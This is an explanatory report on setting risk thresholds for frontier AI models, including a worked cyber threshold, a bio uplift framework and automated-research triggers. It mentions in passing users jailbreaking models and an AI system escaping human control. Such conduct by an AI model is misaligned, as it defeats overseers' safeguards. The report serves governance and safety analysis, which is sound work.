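# Setting risk thresholds for frontier AI models from several quantitative risk models

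## What a risk threshold is and what it needs

A risk threshold is a limit on how much harm, at what likelihood, a developer or regulator will accept from an activity. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades. The idea is newer for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. For these models, a threshold would mark the point at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). They could state those thresholds as capabilities, as estimates of risk or in other terms.

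Using a risk threshold requires a written limit and an estimate of a particular model's risk in the same units, made before the model has done any damage. The estimate is the harder part. In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, proposed a way to make it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They described how to build a "basket" of risk models. Each risk model is a calculation that links an AI system's abilities and conditions of use to real-world harm along one specified path.

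### Risk as a product

Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying three quantities: how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, the probability that the chain reaches its end, and the harm if it does. A scenario is a chain with a given actor, target and method.

Take an invented one, in which criminal groups attack small firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Fifty groups each make 100 attempts a year. To succeed, a group must break in (10% of attempts), then gain administrator rights (40% of break-ins), then extract a payment (50% of the remainder). The probability of success is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2%. If each success costs $400,000, then:

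5,000 attempts × 0.02 × $400,000 = $40 million a year

This is the expected harm, which is the average harm over all the ways the year could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. It is also the baseline risk, since nobody in the example uses AI yet.

Now the criminals get a capable AI model. Ten more groups join in, and each group makes 150 attempts, for a total of 9,000. Break-ins succeed 12% of the time and the next step 50%, which raises the overall probability of success to 3%. Damage per success rises to $500,000. Expected harm becomes 9,000 × 0.03 × $500,000, or $135 million. The uplift, which is the increase over the baseline, is $95 million. The total has more than tripled even though no single input has doubled. Few people would guess that from a general impression of how much AI helps criminals, which is a fair argument for estimating each input separately.

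Multiplying the averages of the inputs treats the inputs as unrelated, although better odds of success would presumably attract more groups. Where this link exists, the multiplication gives too low an answer. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet measure the link.

The baseline is also hard to define. Murray and colleagues define it as a world in which attackers make no or negligible use of AI. One could instead start from the AI systems already on the market, and Koessler and colleagues find it unclear which starting point is right. If existing products had already pushed the ransomware losses to $120 million, a new model that raises them to $135 million would add only $15 million relative to the current market, and many developers could each make a similarly small addition. Including the systems that competitors are expected to release would be even worse, because each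 developer could then excuse its own recklessness by pointing to everyone else's. From here on, the baseline is the world without AI.

Koessler and colleagues also want the increase in risk stated in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is a far greater harm than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. And some scenarios have no baseline, because all of the risk comes from AI, as when an AI system escapes human control.

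### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold limits or flags the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. Compute thresholds are useful because developers can forecast and measure training compute early, but compute is a poor guide to harm. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the frontier developers, warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a compute threshold can miss small models with dangerous abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large, harmless ones. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter.

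A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum uses the example of a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. In early 2025 the Forum found that this was the most common type of threshold in developers' safety frameworks, largely because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. In the ransomware calculation, a model's capability influences nearly every input but fully determines none of them. The inputs also depend on how many people want to attack, whether they can get hold of the model and how well their targets have prepared. Offering a model as a free download instead of behind strict monitoring would change the risk without changing the model's capability.

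A risk threshold applies to the result of the whole calculation, so it is the most direct of the three and the hardest to check. Koessler and colleagues would for now use it mainly to help set capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds" for what this report calls capability thresholds.

Some frameworks are hybrids, such as Meta's of February 2025. It starts with a list of intolerable outcomes and the threat scenarios that could produce them, and Meta assesses whether a model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This is closer to risk modelling than a list of capabilities is, but listing outcomes does not set a limit on their probability.

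### Why a limit needs both harm and probability

A risk threshold has to pair an amount of harm with a likelihood. A limit on the amount alone, such as "No model may cause $1 billion of damage", would rule out every model with any chance of causing that much, which is probably every useful model. If the threshold were only "No more than a 1% chance of harm", it would treat a petty fraud the same as a national blackout.

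A risk threshold also needs a scope. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of 12 months would suit the business cycle, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and so fall outside it. Developers offer their services worldwide, so harm anywhere may have to count. The scope must also specify which causes of harm count. Limiting it to first-order effects would include damage by criminals who use the model but exclude the hardship of workers whom AI displaces.

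A risk threshold can combine probability and severity in two ways. It can limit expected harm, which is the average harm, or it can limit an exceedance probability, which is the chance that harm in a period will be greater than a stated amount. For example, a regulator could use both, limiting expected harm to $100 million a year and the chance of more than $1 billion of harm in any year to 1%.

- Model A brings a 0.5% chance each year of a $50 billion catastrophe and otherwise does no harm. Its expected harm is $250 million, two and a half times the limit. Its chance of exceeding $1 billion is 0.5%, which is acceptable.
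- Model B brings a 3% chance each year of a $2 billion loss and otherwise does no harm. Its expected harm is $60 million, which is acceptable. Its chance of exceeding $1 billion is 3%, three times the limit.

Model A passes the exceedance limit because the limit depends only on whether a loss exceeds a set size, not on how far. The catastrophe could cost $500 billion and the probability of exceeding that size would still be 0.5%. Model B passes the limit on expected harm because that limit averages a rare loss over the many years without one. Regulators who limit deaths often set several pairs of death toll and permitted yearly frequency, with lower frequencies for accidents that kill more people. Engineers plot these pairs on an F/N diagram, with the number of deaths on one axis and the yearly frequency on the other.

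The phrase "a 10% probability of more than $1 billion" is ambiguous. It can mean that harm will exceed $1 billion in one year out of ten, or that the analyst is 10% sure that the yearly average exceeds $1 billion. Murray and colleagues produce figures of the second kind. They use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs and records each result. The spread in their results reflects the experts' uncertainty about averages and does not include variation between years. If everyone agreed on the numbers for Model B, such a simulation would return $60 million every time and give a zero probability of exceeding $1 billion, although the true chance in any year is 3%. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risks in which rare, huge losses dominate, and they advise modelling those separately. An exceedance limit on yearly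 harm therefore needs more than their simulation currently supplies.

### Two established limits

Both AI papers cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's figure of one in a billion. Under the FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each catastrophic failure condition of a large aircraft should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A single aircraft flying continuously would take about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

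The number applies to each failure condition separately because checking the combined total proved impractical. In the 1960s the British regulator, then certifying Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. That left one per ten million flight hours for all system failures together. The regulator assumed, without counting them, that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA adds that the figures are not targets for accident rates, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

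The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage, an accident that damages the fuel inside a reactor. A fleet of 100 reactors, each exactly at the benchmark, would average one such accident a century. The NRC has treated the benchmark as a "subsidiary goal", because core damage is a proxy for the harm that matters, cancer deaths among the public. The benchmark comes from safety goals that limit the risk from a plant to 0.1% of the other risks people face.

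The NRC also has an equivalent of uplift. Under the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a plant owner may propose a change that raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per reactor-year without calculating the plant's total core damage frequency. If that total appears to be well above one in 10,000 per reactor-year, the owner should look for ways to reduce it. Both figures are approximate guides.

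Neither figure carries over to AI. Flight hours and reactor-years have no obvious counterpart, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation can draw on empirical data and well-understood failures. There is also little convention to borrow. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the yearly frequency that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

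### Different scenarios and rival models

The risk models in a basket describe different scenarios whose harms can all occur in the same year, so the total is the sum of their estimates. Suppose AI adds $95 million a year to ransomware losses, $30 million to bank fraud and $25 million to attacks on power grids. The total is $150 million, which exceeds a limit of $100 million. The average is $50 million, which is under the limit but doesn't correspond to any loss that would occur. If analysts then find a fourth scenario worth $10 million, the total rises to $160 million but the average falls to $40 million, so averaging would make the AI model look safer after a more thorough search for risks.

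Regulators add risks in this way. The NRC calls adding average results across hazards "mathematically correct" on the grounds that the hazards are independent. Expected harms can be added even when the scenarios influence one another, provided no loss is counted twice. US rocket-launch rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulator later merged these into a single limit of one in 10,000, which is close to the sum of the three.

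Exceedance probabilities cannot simply be added across scenarios. If two scenarios each cause exactly $600 million in harm a year, neither alone has any chance of exceeding $1 billion, but together they exceed it every year. The analyst has to combine the scenarios' full distributions of harm and calculate the probability from the result.

When rival models estimate the harm from the same scenario, adding their results would count the same victims twice. If one team puts the uplift from a ransomware scenario at $95 million and another puts it at $20 million, the sum is $115 million, which neither team believes. Someone has to reconcile the two figures, perhaps by tracing the disagreement to an assumption, averaging the estimates or keeping the whole range. Murray and colleagues face a smaller version of this problem when their experts disagree about one scenario. In each run of the simulation,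 they take all the inputs from one randomly chosen expert, so the final distribution blends the experts' views.

The two cases are not always distinct. A model of ransomware against small firms and a model of ransomware against hospitals both count hospitals that are small firms. Before adding their estimates, the analysts would have to redefine the scenarios so that they no longer overlap.

### Where the basket comes from

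The basket is a compromise. Murray and colleagues would prefer a single number for total risk, but they found that experts could give credible estimates only for very detailed scenarios, so they gave up some breadth. For cyberattacks alone, their lists of actors, targets and methods yield 560 combinations, which they narrow down by historical frequency, plausibility and the ways AI helps attackers. They use the word "basket" when comparing their approach with that of Rodriguez and colleagues, who identified representative attacks from more than 12,000 incidents involving AI and examined how much AI cuts the cost of the hardest steps. A four-step outline then connects the basket to an overall threshold.

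Most frontier developers instead base their decisions on capability thresholds. An analyst could also model a whole area of risk with a single Bayesian network, a diagram of linked uncertain quantities used to compute and update probabilities. Murray and colleagues use such networks within their individual risk models. Luca Righetti and John Halstead estimate more directly how a given test result would change the probability of a catastrophe, such as how much more likely a terrorist epidemic becomes if AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting, can use estimates from any of these methods as evidence.

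## From one overall limit to a limit for each risk model

### Why SaferAI wants a basket

The case for the basket starts from a criticism of capability thresholds. In a 2024 essay, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI argued that a company chooses a tolerance for risk whenever it chooses a capability threshold, even if it doesn't realize it. In the essay's example of a typical conversation about whether safeguards are good enough, one person objects that a scenario could kill more than a million people, and another puts the chance at about 5%. When the first person asks if 5% is acceptable, the other says yes, because safeguards can't get it much lower and holding back has risks too. By then they are arguing about how much risk to accept, which no test of the AI model can settle.

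*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) adds that most published risk estimates stop at capability scores. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), safeguards are also harder to justify and calibrate when they aren't tied to a concrete path to harm.

A basket of scenarios provides those paths without a model of everything. Murray and colleagues accept that the scenarios must represent enough of the risk to support a decision on release. They like that numerical predictions can turn out wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely move, the model has to be reviewed, whereas a prediction of "significant" uplift is consistent with almost any outcome. This check is weaker than it sounds, because AI capabilities and attack trends are both changing fast and, as Murray and colleagues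 concede, it is hard to attribute a change in attacks to a particular level of AI capability.

SaferAI's essay adds the practical argument that a regulator can set a tolerance for harm and leave it unchanged, but would have to keep rewriting a list of capabilities and matching safeguards as the technology changed. It also cites nuclear power, where early risk estimates were poor but publishing them drew outside criticism that improved them.

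### The four steps

Murray and colleagues describe in a single sentence how to get from a basket to a threshold. Analysts relate each modelled scenario to the broader category it represents, translate the general risk threshold to the level of the risk model, identify the mitigation needed to stay below that threshold, and measure whether the mitigation in place is enough. The paper gives no formula or example, so the arithmetic below shows one way to fill in the steps, using only invented numbers.

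Suppose a regulator limits the expected damage that a new AI model may add to $1,000 million a year. The regulator reserves $250 million for kinds of harm that nobody has modelled, which leaves $750 million. The basket has three risk models, covering ransomware against small firms, payment fraud against pensioners and an attack on a regional power grid. For the AI model under review, the estimates of added damage are $60 million, $50 million and $30 million a year, respectively.

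These three figures total $140 million, and it would be a mistake to compare that total with the limit. Each scenario stands for a category, such as all AI-assisted ransomware, and accounts for only part of the category's harm. That part is the scenario share. Dividing a scenario's estimate by its share gives an estimate for the category:

$60 million ÷ 0.20 = $300 million

| Category | Scenario estimate ($m) | Scenario share | Category estimate ($m) | Category limit ($m) | Scenario limit ($m) |
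|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 60 | 20% | 300 | 281.25 | 56.25 |
| Fraud | 50 | 25% | 200 | 187.50 | 46.88 |
| Infrastructure | 30 | 10% | 300 | 281.25 | 28.13 |
| Total | 140 | | 800 | 750 | 131.25 |

The AI model is therefore $50 million over the available $750 million, although the raw scenario total was only 14% of the overall limit. The power-grid scenario has the smallest estimate, but its share is so low that it represents as much harm as the ransomware scenario. Any error in a share directly affects the category estimate. The share must also describe the damage that AI adds, which may be distributed differently from past losses. For example, small firms might suffer 20% of today's ransomware damage but 40% of the damage AI adds.

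Unlike the shares, the reserve is for harms outside all three categories. It doesn't need to cover other ransomware, because scaling up the ransomware scenario allows for that. The calculation does not show that $250 million is the right size for the reserve.

### Dividing the limit

The simplest way to remove the excess is to reduce every category by the same percentage. The available $750 million is 93.75% of the $800 million estimate, so each category loses 6.25%. Each scenario's limit is its category's limit multiplied by the scenario's share of that category. For ransomware, this is $281.25 million × 0.20, or $56.25 million.

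The regulator could instead take the whole $50 million from one category and hold the other two at their current estimates:

- Taking it from ransomware lowers that scenario's limit from $60 million to $50 million, a cut of 16.7%.
- Taking it from fraud lowers that limit from $50 million to $37.5 million, a cut of 25%.
- Taking it from infrastructure lowers that limit from $30 million to $25 million, a cut of 16.7%.

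All of these bring the total to $750 million, so the choice between them depends on what the safeguards cost. Suppose preventing a dollar of damage costs the developer and its honest customers 20 cents for ransomware, 50 cents for fraud and a full dollar for infrastructure. The proportional cut costs $28.75 million. Making the whole cut in ransomware costs $10 million, provided the 20-cent rate holds for the whole cut.

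There is still a case for proportional cuts, because a regulator rarely knows those costs and a cut concentrated in one category relies entirely on one risk model being right. However, the proportional rule gives the largest allowance to whichever category already does the most harm. Equal shares, which the British regulator gave to Concorde's failure conditions, would be worse here. Each category would get $250 million, so ransomware and infrastructure would each have to be cut by $50 million, while fraud would be $50 million below its limit. The total cut would be twice as large as necessary.

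A developer might also want to divide the limit among risk models according to expected benefit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk tolerance as a budget that developers may "spend". A company that wants its next AI model to be good at coding could assign more of the budget to cyberattacks and accept a tighter limit for other risks. This makes sense for the company, but it is less obviously fair to the people who would suffer the extra cyberattacks. Campos and colleagues do want expert input on the allocation.

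Each separate limit could be binding, or only their total could be. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating AI risk continuously, splits a risk budget among datasets, hardware and models, but its formal test compares only the total risk with the total budget. In the example, suppose another AI model's three scenarios come to $70 million, $30 million and $20 million. Its category estimates are $350 million, $120 million and $200 million, for a total of $670 million, which is below the overall limit of $750 million. But the $70 million ransomware scenario exceeds its own limit of $56.25 million, so binding separate limits would reject an AI model that the overall limit allows. The advantage of separate limits is that a team can check one scenario without waiting for results from the others.

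### Finding and testing the safeguards

A 6.25% cut means that safeguards must prevent one dollar in every sixteen of added damage. A developer can use the risk model to help decide where to apply them. For example, the developer could screen its customers so that fewer criminal groups get access, or train the AI model to refuse help with the step that attackers find hardest.

But the safeguard has to work across the whole category. A filter designed around ransomware attacks on small firms might cut that scenario from $60 million to $56.25 million without reducing attacks on hospitals or city governments. The scenario would then meet its limit, but the category total would have fallen by only $3.75 million of the required $18.75 million.

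The next step is to test the safeguards in place. Campos and colleagues propose "key control indicators", which are measurable signs of how well safeguards work. One example is the number of times a month that users "jailbreak" the AI model, or trick it into ignoring its restrictions. If an indicator misses its target and the developer cannot fix this, Campos and colleagues would have the developer pause development.

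Testers can count jailbreaks but can't directly measure prevented damage, so they have to run their results back through the risk model to compare them with the 6.25% target. Suppose the resulting estimate is 10%, with a plausible range from 4% to 16%. The best estimate meets the target, but the low end does not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and a regulator who wanted a margin here would use the 4% figure.

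### From a damage limit to a benchmark score

Engineers training an AI model can measure its benchmark scores but not the damage it might cause next year. If a risk model gives the expected damage at each score, an analyst can find the capability threshold, which is the score at which expected damage reaches the limit.

Early versions of the necessary curves exist. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models that give uplift as a function of scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. To build such a curve, Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine that a given benchmark task is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, and then to estimate an input to the risk model, such as an attacker's chance of breaking in. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty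 and interpolate between the answers.

In the invented example, suppose that the ransomware scenario adds these amounts of damage under the developer's current safeguards:

| Benchmark score | Added damage a year ($m) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 45 |
| 60% | 60 |
| 70% | 80 |

The AI model under review scores 60%. Between 50% and 60%, each percentage point adds $1.5 million in damage, so damage reaches the $56.25 million limit at a score of 57.5%. If the developer adds safeguards that prevent a quarter of the damage at every score, damage reaches the limit at 67.5%, where it would have been $75 million without them. The added safeguards therefore raise the capability threshold by ten points, although the limit on harm stays the same.

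The half points are more precise than the evidence supports, because the curve is drawn between a few expert judgements, each with a wide range. A regulator who wanted 90% confidence that expected damage stays within the limit would have to set the threshold lower.

The 2024 essay had already proposed stating thresholds in this paired form. A company would first define its risk tolerance in numbers, then derive pairs of a capability threshold and a "mitigation objective", the level of protection needed once an AI model reaches that capability. Its example pairs ASL-3, a level of dangerous capability in Anthropic's safety policy, with security level 4, a standard of protection against theft of the AI model. Campos and colleagues extend the idea so that any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the required protection determine the third. They think that in practice companies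 will have to adjust the capability threshold, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks.

In their example, which they say is fictional, a developer whose AI model reaches 60% on Cybench must maintain security level 3 to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They add that such links are still challenging to establish with current methods. The limit in this example is an exceedance probability, so a regulator could not divide it among scenarios with the simple arithmetic used above. By 2026 the best AI models scored about 93% on Cybench, which leaves little room for a higher threshold on the same test.

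### A cyber threshold from ten pathways

That 93% comes from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which tries to use risk modelling to derive thresholds that every developer could share. It calls for common minimums that outsiders can check and that any company may exceed. The companies' thresholds are hard to compare because they are worded differently. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's describes what the AI model can do. Anthropic deferred a decision on a cyber threshold, then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026.

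For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues work from the top down. They start with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then divide the $500 billion among ten attack pathways, from mass phishing by unskilled criminals to the strategic compromise of a whole country. The method needs no scenario shares because the pathways add up to the total by construction. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the pathway figures to produce this total, so the figures are not independent evidence.

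Phishing for passwords shows how the calculation runs. The baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. Anterola and colleagues assume that a very capable AI model adds 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these succeed:

16 million attempts × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion of added harm

This counts only the new attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 80 million attempts to 12%, the added harm would be $35.2 billion, so the result depends heavily on assumptions about who uses the AI model. Across all ten pathways, the central estimate is $67.9 billion a year for an AI model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

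The estimate assumes a public API, an online service that lets any customer send requests to the AI model. For other ways of releasing the model, Anterola and colleagues multiply each pathway's harm by an "exposure scalar", which is the harm relative to release through a public API. Open weights, which anyone can download and modify, get a scalar of 2. A trusted API, open only to vetted customers, gets 0.001 for the least skilled attackers and 0.09 for the most advanced, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer more easily than a petty criminal can.

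| Release condition | Added harm a year, $500bn baseline | Range for baselines of $100bn to $1tn |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| API with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Trusted API | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

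They compare these figures with $1 billion, an amount from California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI. To get below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, or about 0.74% for a limit of $500 million. This calculation applies SaferAI's third step, turning a limit on harm into a target for safeguards. Nobody has yet shown that a real system of vetting and monitoring meets the target. The trusted API meets it in the table only because Anterola and colleagues assigned it scalars that they describe as uncited priors.

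The $1 billion comparison is also loose, as they acknowledge. California's figure concerns a single incident, whereas theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small thefts. About 73% of that total comes from the least skilled attackers, who use methods such as phishing and basic malware. AI may also help defenders most against these methods, but they leave defence out of the central estimate. Even if defensive AI cancelled all of that 73%, about $18 billion would remain, so they are confident only that the yearly total under public access exceeds $1 billion. That confidence still depends on their assumptions about how much AI helps the stronger attackers.

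The capability threshold comes from a separate proposal by Anterola and colleagues. They propose stricter safeguards once an AI model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network from start to finish, using no more than 100 million tokens (the units of text an AI model processes). In the results they collected, no model released before 2026 had done this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The threshold would have applied to both. In practice, OpenAI's policy triggered safeguards for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview. Higher thresholds would cover the autonomous discovery of software flaws and attacks on well-defended targets.

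Anterola and colleagues say that this trigger does not depend on the dollar calculation. It could hardly depend on it, because their risk model still estimates about $49.9 billion in added harm when the AI model never completes the simulated attack. That estimate assumes low-skilled attackers still get the full amount of help, though an older AI model would presumably give them less. Taken at face value, however, it means the $1 billion limit would require restrictions well before the proposed trigger does. The area with the best data still lacks a way to convert a limit on harm into a particular test score.

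The trigger also has a statistical flaw. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run won't set off the trigger. But with the type of interval they specify, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. For example, one completion in ten attempts gives a 95% interval that starts at about 0.25%. Requiring two or three completions, or a lower bound above some positive rate, would do what they intend.

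### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but do not produce an estimate. In cybersecurity, researchers can use breach reports and victim surveys to correct bad guesses. For biological weapons, the yearly number of sophisticated attacks is effectively zero, nobody has observed a complete modern attack succeed, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three quantities, but there are no outcomes to check their estimates against.

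They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the pathogen, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. The available tests cover these unevenly. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best AI models score about 52%, against 22% for experts. Older tests of planning are so easy that they no longer distinguish between AI models. Acquisition, formulation and delivery depend more on physical work and hands-on skill, and there is little evidence on them. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering a whole attack. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory protocols as those without it. For Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals,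 so both the rise and the dip could be due to chance.

The physical stages are somewhat reassuring, because the probability of a complete attack cannot exceed the probability of its hardest stage. Anterola and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on this too much. An attacker may have several ways to acquire or spread a pathogen, which makes those stages easier than any single route suggests, and laboratory automation is lowering the physical barriers. Doubling the chance of success at an early stage also doubles the chance of the whole attack, however hard the later stages are. That chance may still be tiny, but the expected harm can be large if an attack would kill millions of people.

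They describe what a threshold would look like but do not set one. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, and a Monte Carlo simulation would combine the estimates. The threshold would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift were above a level fixed in advance, such as a doubling, and if the uplift came mainly from acquisition, formulation and delivery. Those estimates do not exist yet, so a regulator with a basket like the one above would have a limit for biological harm but no trustworthy estimate to compare with it.

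### Automated AI research

For AI systems that speed up AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for the least demanding commitment that the main companies' policies already imply. They don't attempt a harm estimate because such systems have no single path to harm, since faster progress could worsen every other risk, and there is no precedent to learn from.

OpenAI's policy refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Anthropic's to twice the expected rate over a year. If "several months" means three, both amount to twelve extra months of progress. Five times the normal rate adds four extra months of progress each month for three months, and twice the normal rate adds one each month for a year. The proposed threshold is progress at five times the trend for at least three months.

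To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161 and Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier, scored 145, a rise of about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, which they draw between just two Claude models, was about 16.4 points a year. The new rate is 2.66 times the earlier one, so Mythos Preview does not cross the threshold. The increase does exceed the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but it covers less than five months, and there is no evidence that automated research caused it.

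A threshold of this kind is not based on an estimate of damage, so it cannot be assigned a share of the $1,000 million and would have to apply alongside the overall limit as a separate condition. It also measures acceleration that has already happened. By the time the index shows a fivefold acceleration, the AI model that set the record is already available to speed up work on its successor.

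## The case for deciding by capability thresholds

Most frontier developers also set their thresholds without estimating damage. The best argument for this is that anyone's knowledge of a model is limited before its release.

### What a developer can observe

In the ransomware calculation, a developer can measure how often the AI model breaks into a test network and repeat the test after every change to the model. The developer cannot observe how many criminal groups will try to use the model or how well their victims will be defended.

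Suppose the test measures the model's abilities perfectly, but the number of attacks a year and the damage from each could both be three times higher or lower than the best guess. The estimate of total yearly damage could then be nine times too high or too low. A best estimate of $90 million a year could mean anything from $10 million to $810 million, so it would not show whether the model meets a limit of $100 million. More testing of the model would not narrow that range.

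Koessler and colleagues point out that some of the missing information is split between governments, which have intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points, and developers, which know what their models can do and how customers use them. Past incidents provide little data, so estimates rely heavily on modelling and expert judgement, which are unreliable for rare, very large losses. Estimating misuse risk also differs from estimating the risk that a worn aircraft part will fail, because criminals will look for ways around a new filter.

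Capability tests have flaws too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that simulated networks may have no defenders, that AI models may have seen published solutions during training, and that developers equip their models with different tools, which makes results hard to compare. The Forum therefore wants developers to base their decisions on several kinds of evidence together. Still, developers can fix many of these flaws before any harm occurs by building better tests.

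### A capability test, then a judgement of risk

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes an "enabling capability threshold" from a threshold for acceptable training or deployment. A model crosses the enabling threshold when it has an ability that could lead to extreme harm without added safeguards. The developer then decides whether it may release the model or train it further, given the safeguards and society's ability to withstand an attack. In current practice, developers make this second decision, which is about risk, using qualitative standards. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether its own "appropriately mitigate" it.

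The Frontier Model Forum favours this order because developers don't have to put safeguards in place for abilities that no model has yet, but have agreed in advance what will make those safeguards necessary. It describes the quantification of AI risk as "nascent" and says that existing estimates often come from consulting experts. It thinks risk thresholds could provide a more direct basis for decisions if robust methods become available. The Forum's members are the companies that a numerical limit would bind, so they have an interest in delaying one. But Koessler and colleagues, who work at a research centre and favour risk thresholds in principle, make the same criticism of the estimates.

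For cyberattacks, the Forum reports that its members have largely converged on two tests. One is whether an AI model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is whether the model can conduct a whole attack without human intervention. Evaluators compare the model's help with the help available elsewhere on steps that usually stop attackers, such as finding a previously unknown flaw or writing complex malware. In effect, they examine the middle of the ransomware calculation but not the number of attempts or the damage from each.

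The Forum acknowledges that the frameworks generally have no thresholds for help to highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although these may be able to do the most harm. Such attackers presumably need less help from AI, but a small improvement to a very destructive attack could add more harm than a large improvement to many minor ones. Comparing the two requires roughly multiplying the size of the improvement by the harm the attacks would do, even if the result may be off by more than a factor of ten.

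### Risk thresholds in the background

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular AI model. Companies would use risk estimates early, when they decide which abilities should trigger which safeguards. They would then base release decisions mainly on test results, which are much less uncertain than the risk estimates.

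They also insist that risk thresholds should "inform" decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or bring in outside evaluators for more tests. A company could even leave a capability threshold unchanged after finding that it permits too much risk, because the capability has large benefits or because there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it gives companies a lot of leeway, since a company that dislikes an estimate can nearly always find a reason to distrust it.

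One might wonder what the risk threshold is for, if a company may overrule it. Koessler and colleagues give several reasons, and two of them bear directly on capability thresholds:

- A company that chooses its capability thresholds without estimating risk may tolerate far more expected harm in one area than in another without noticing. Limits in deaths or dollars make the areas comparable.
- Companies seemed in 2024 to ask mainly whether an ability could lead to disaster, and much less how likely that was. This can make a capability threshold too strict, for example when few malicious actors would have access to the model.

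Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds an increasingly direct role in decisions if risk estimates became more reliable. They don't tie this change to a single date or event. The more heavily a decision depends on a risk estimate, the more reliable the estimate has to be. In the meantime, they want companies and regulators to practise making estimates and to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm, because otherwise the estimates cannot improve. A developer that relies on capability thresholds because the data are poor, but does nothing to improve the data, is following only part of their advice.

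### How current frameworks decide

The cyber thresholds that the Forum collected in January 2026 show how little of the risk calculation reaches the written rules.

| Developer | Condition for the threshold | Probability or amount of harm | Paths to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("Critical") | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new attacks on hardened targets | None | Two, either of which is enough |
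| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | None | Open-ended, with three examples |
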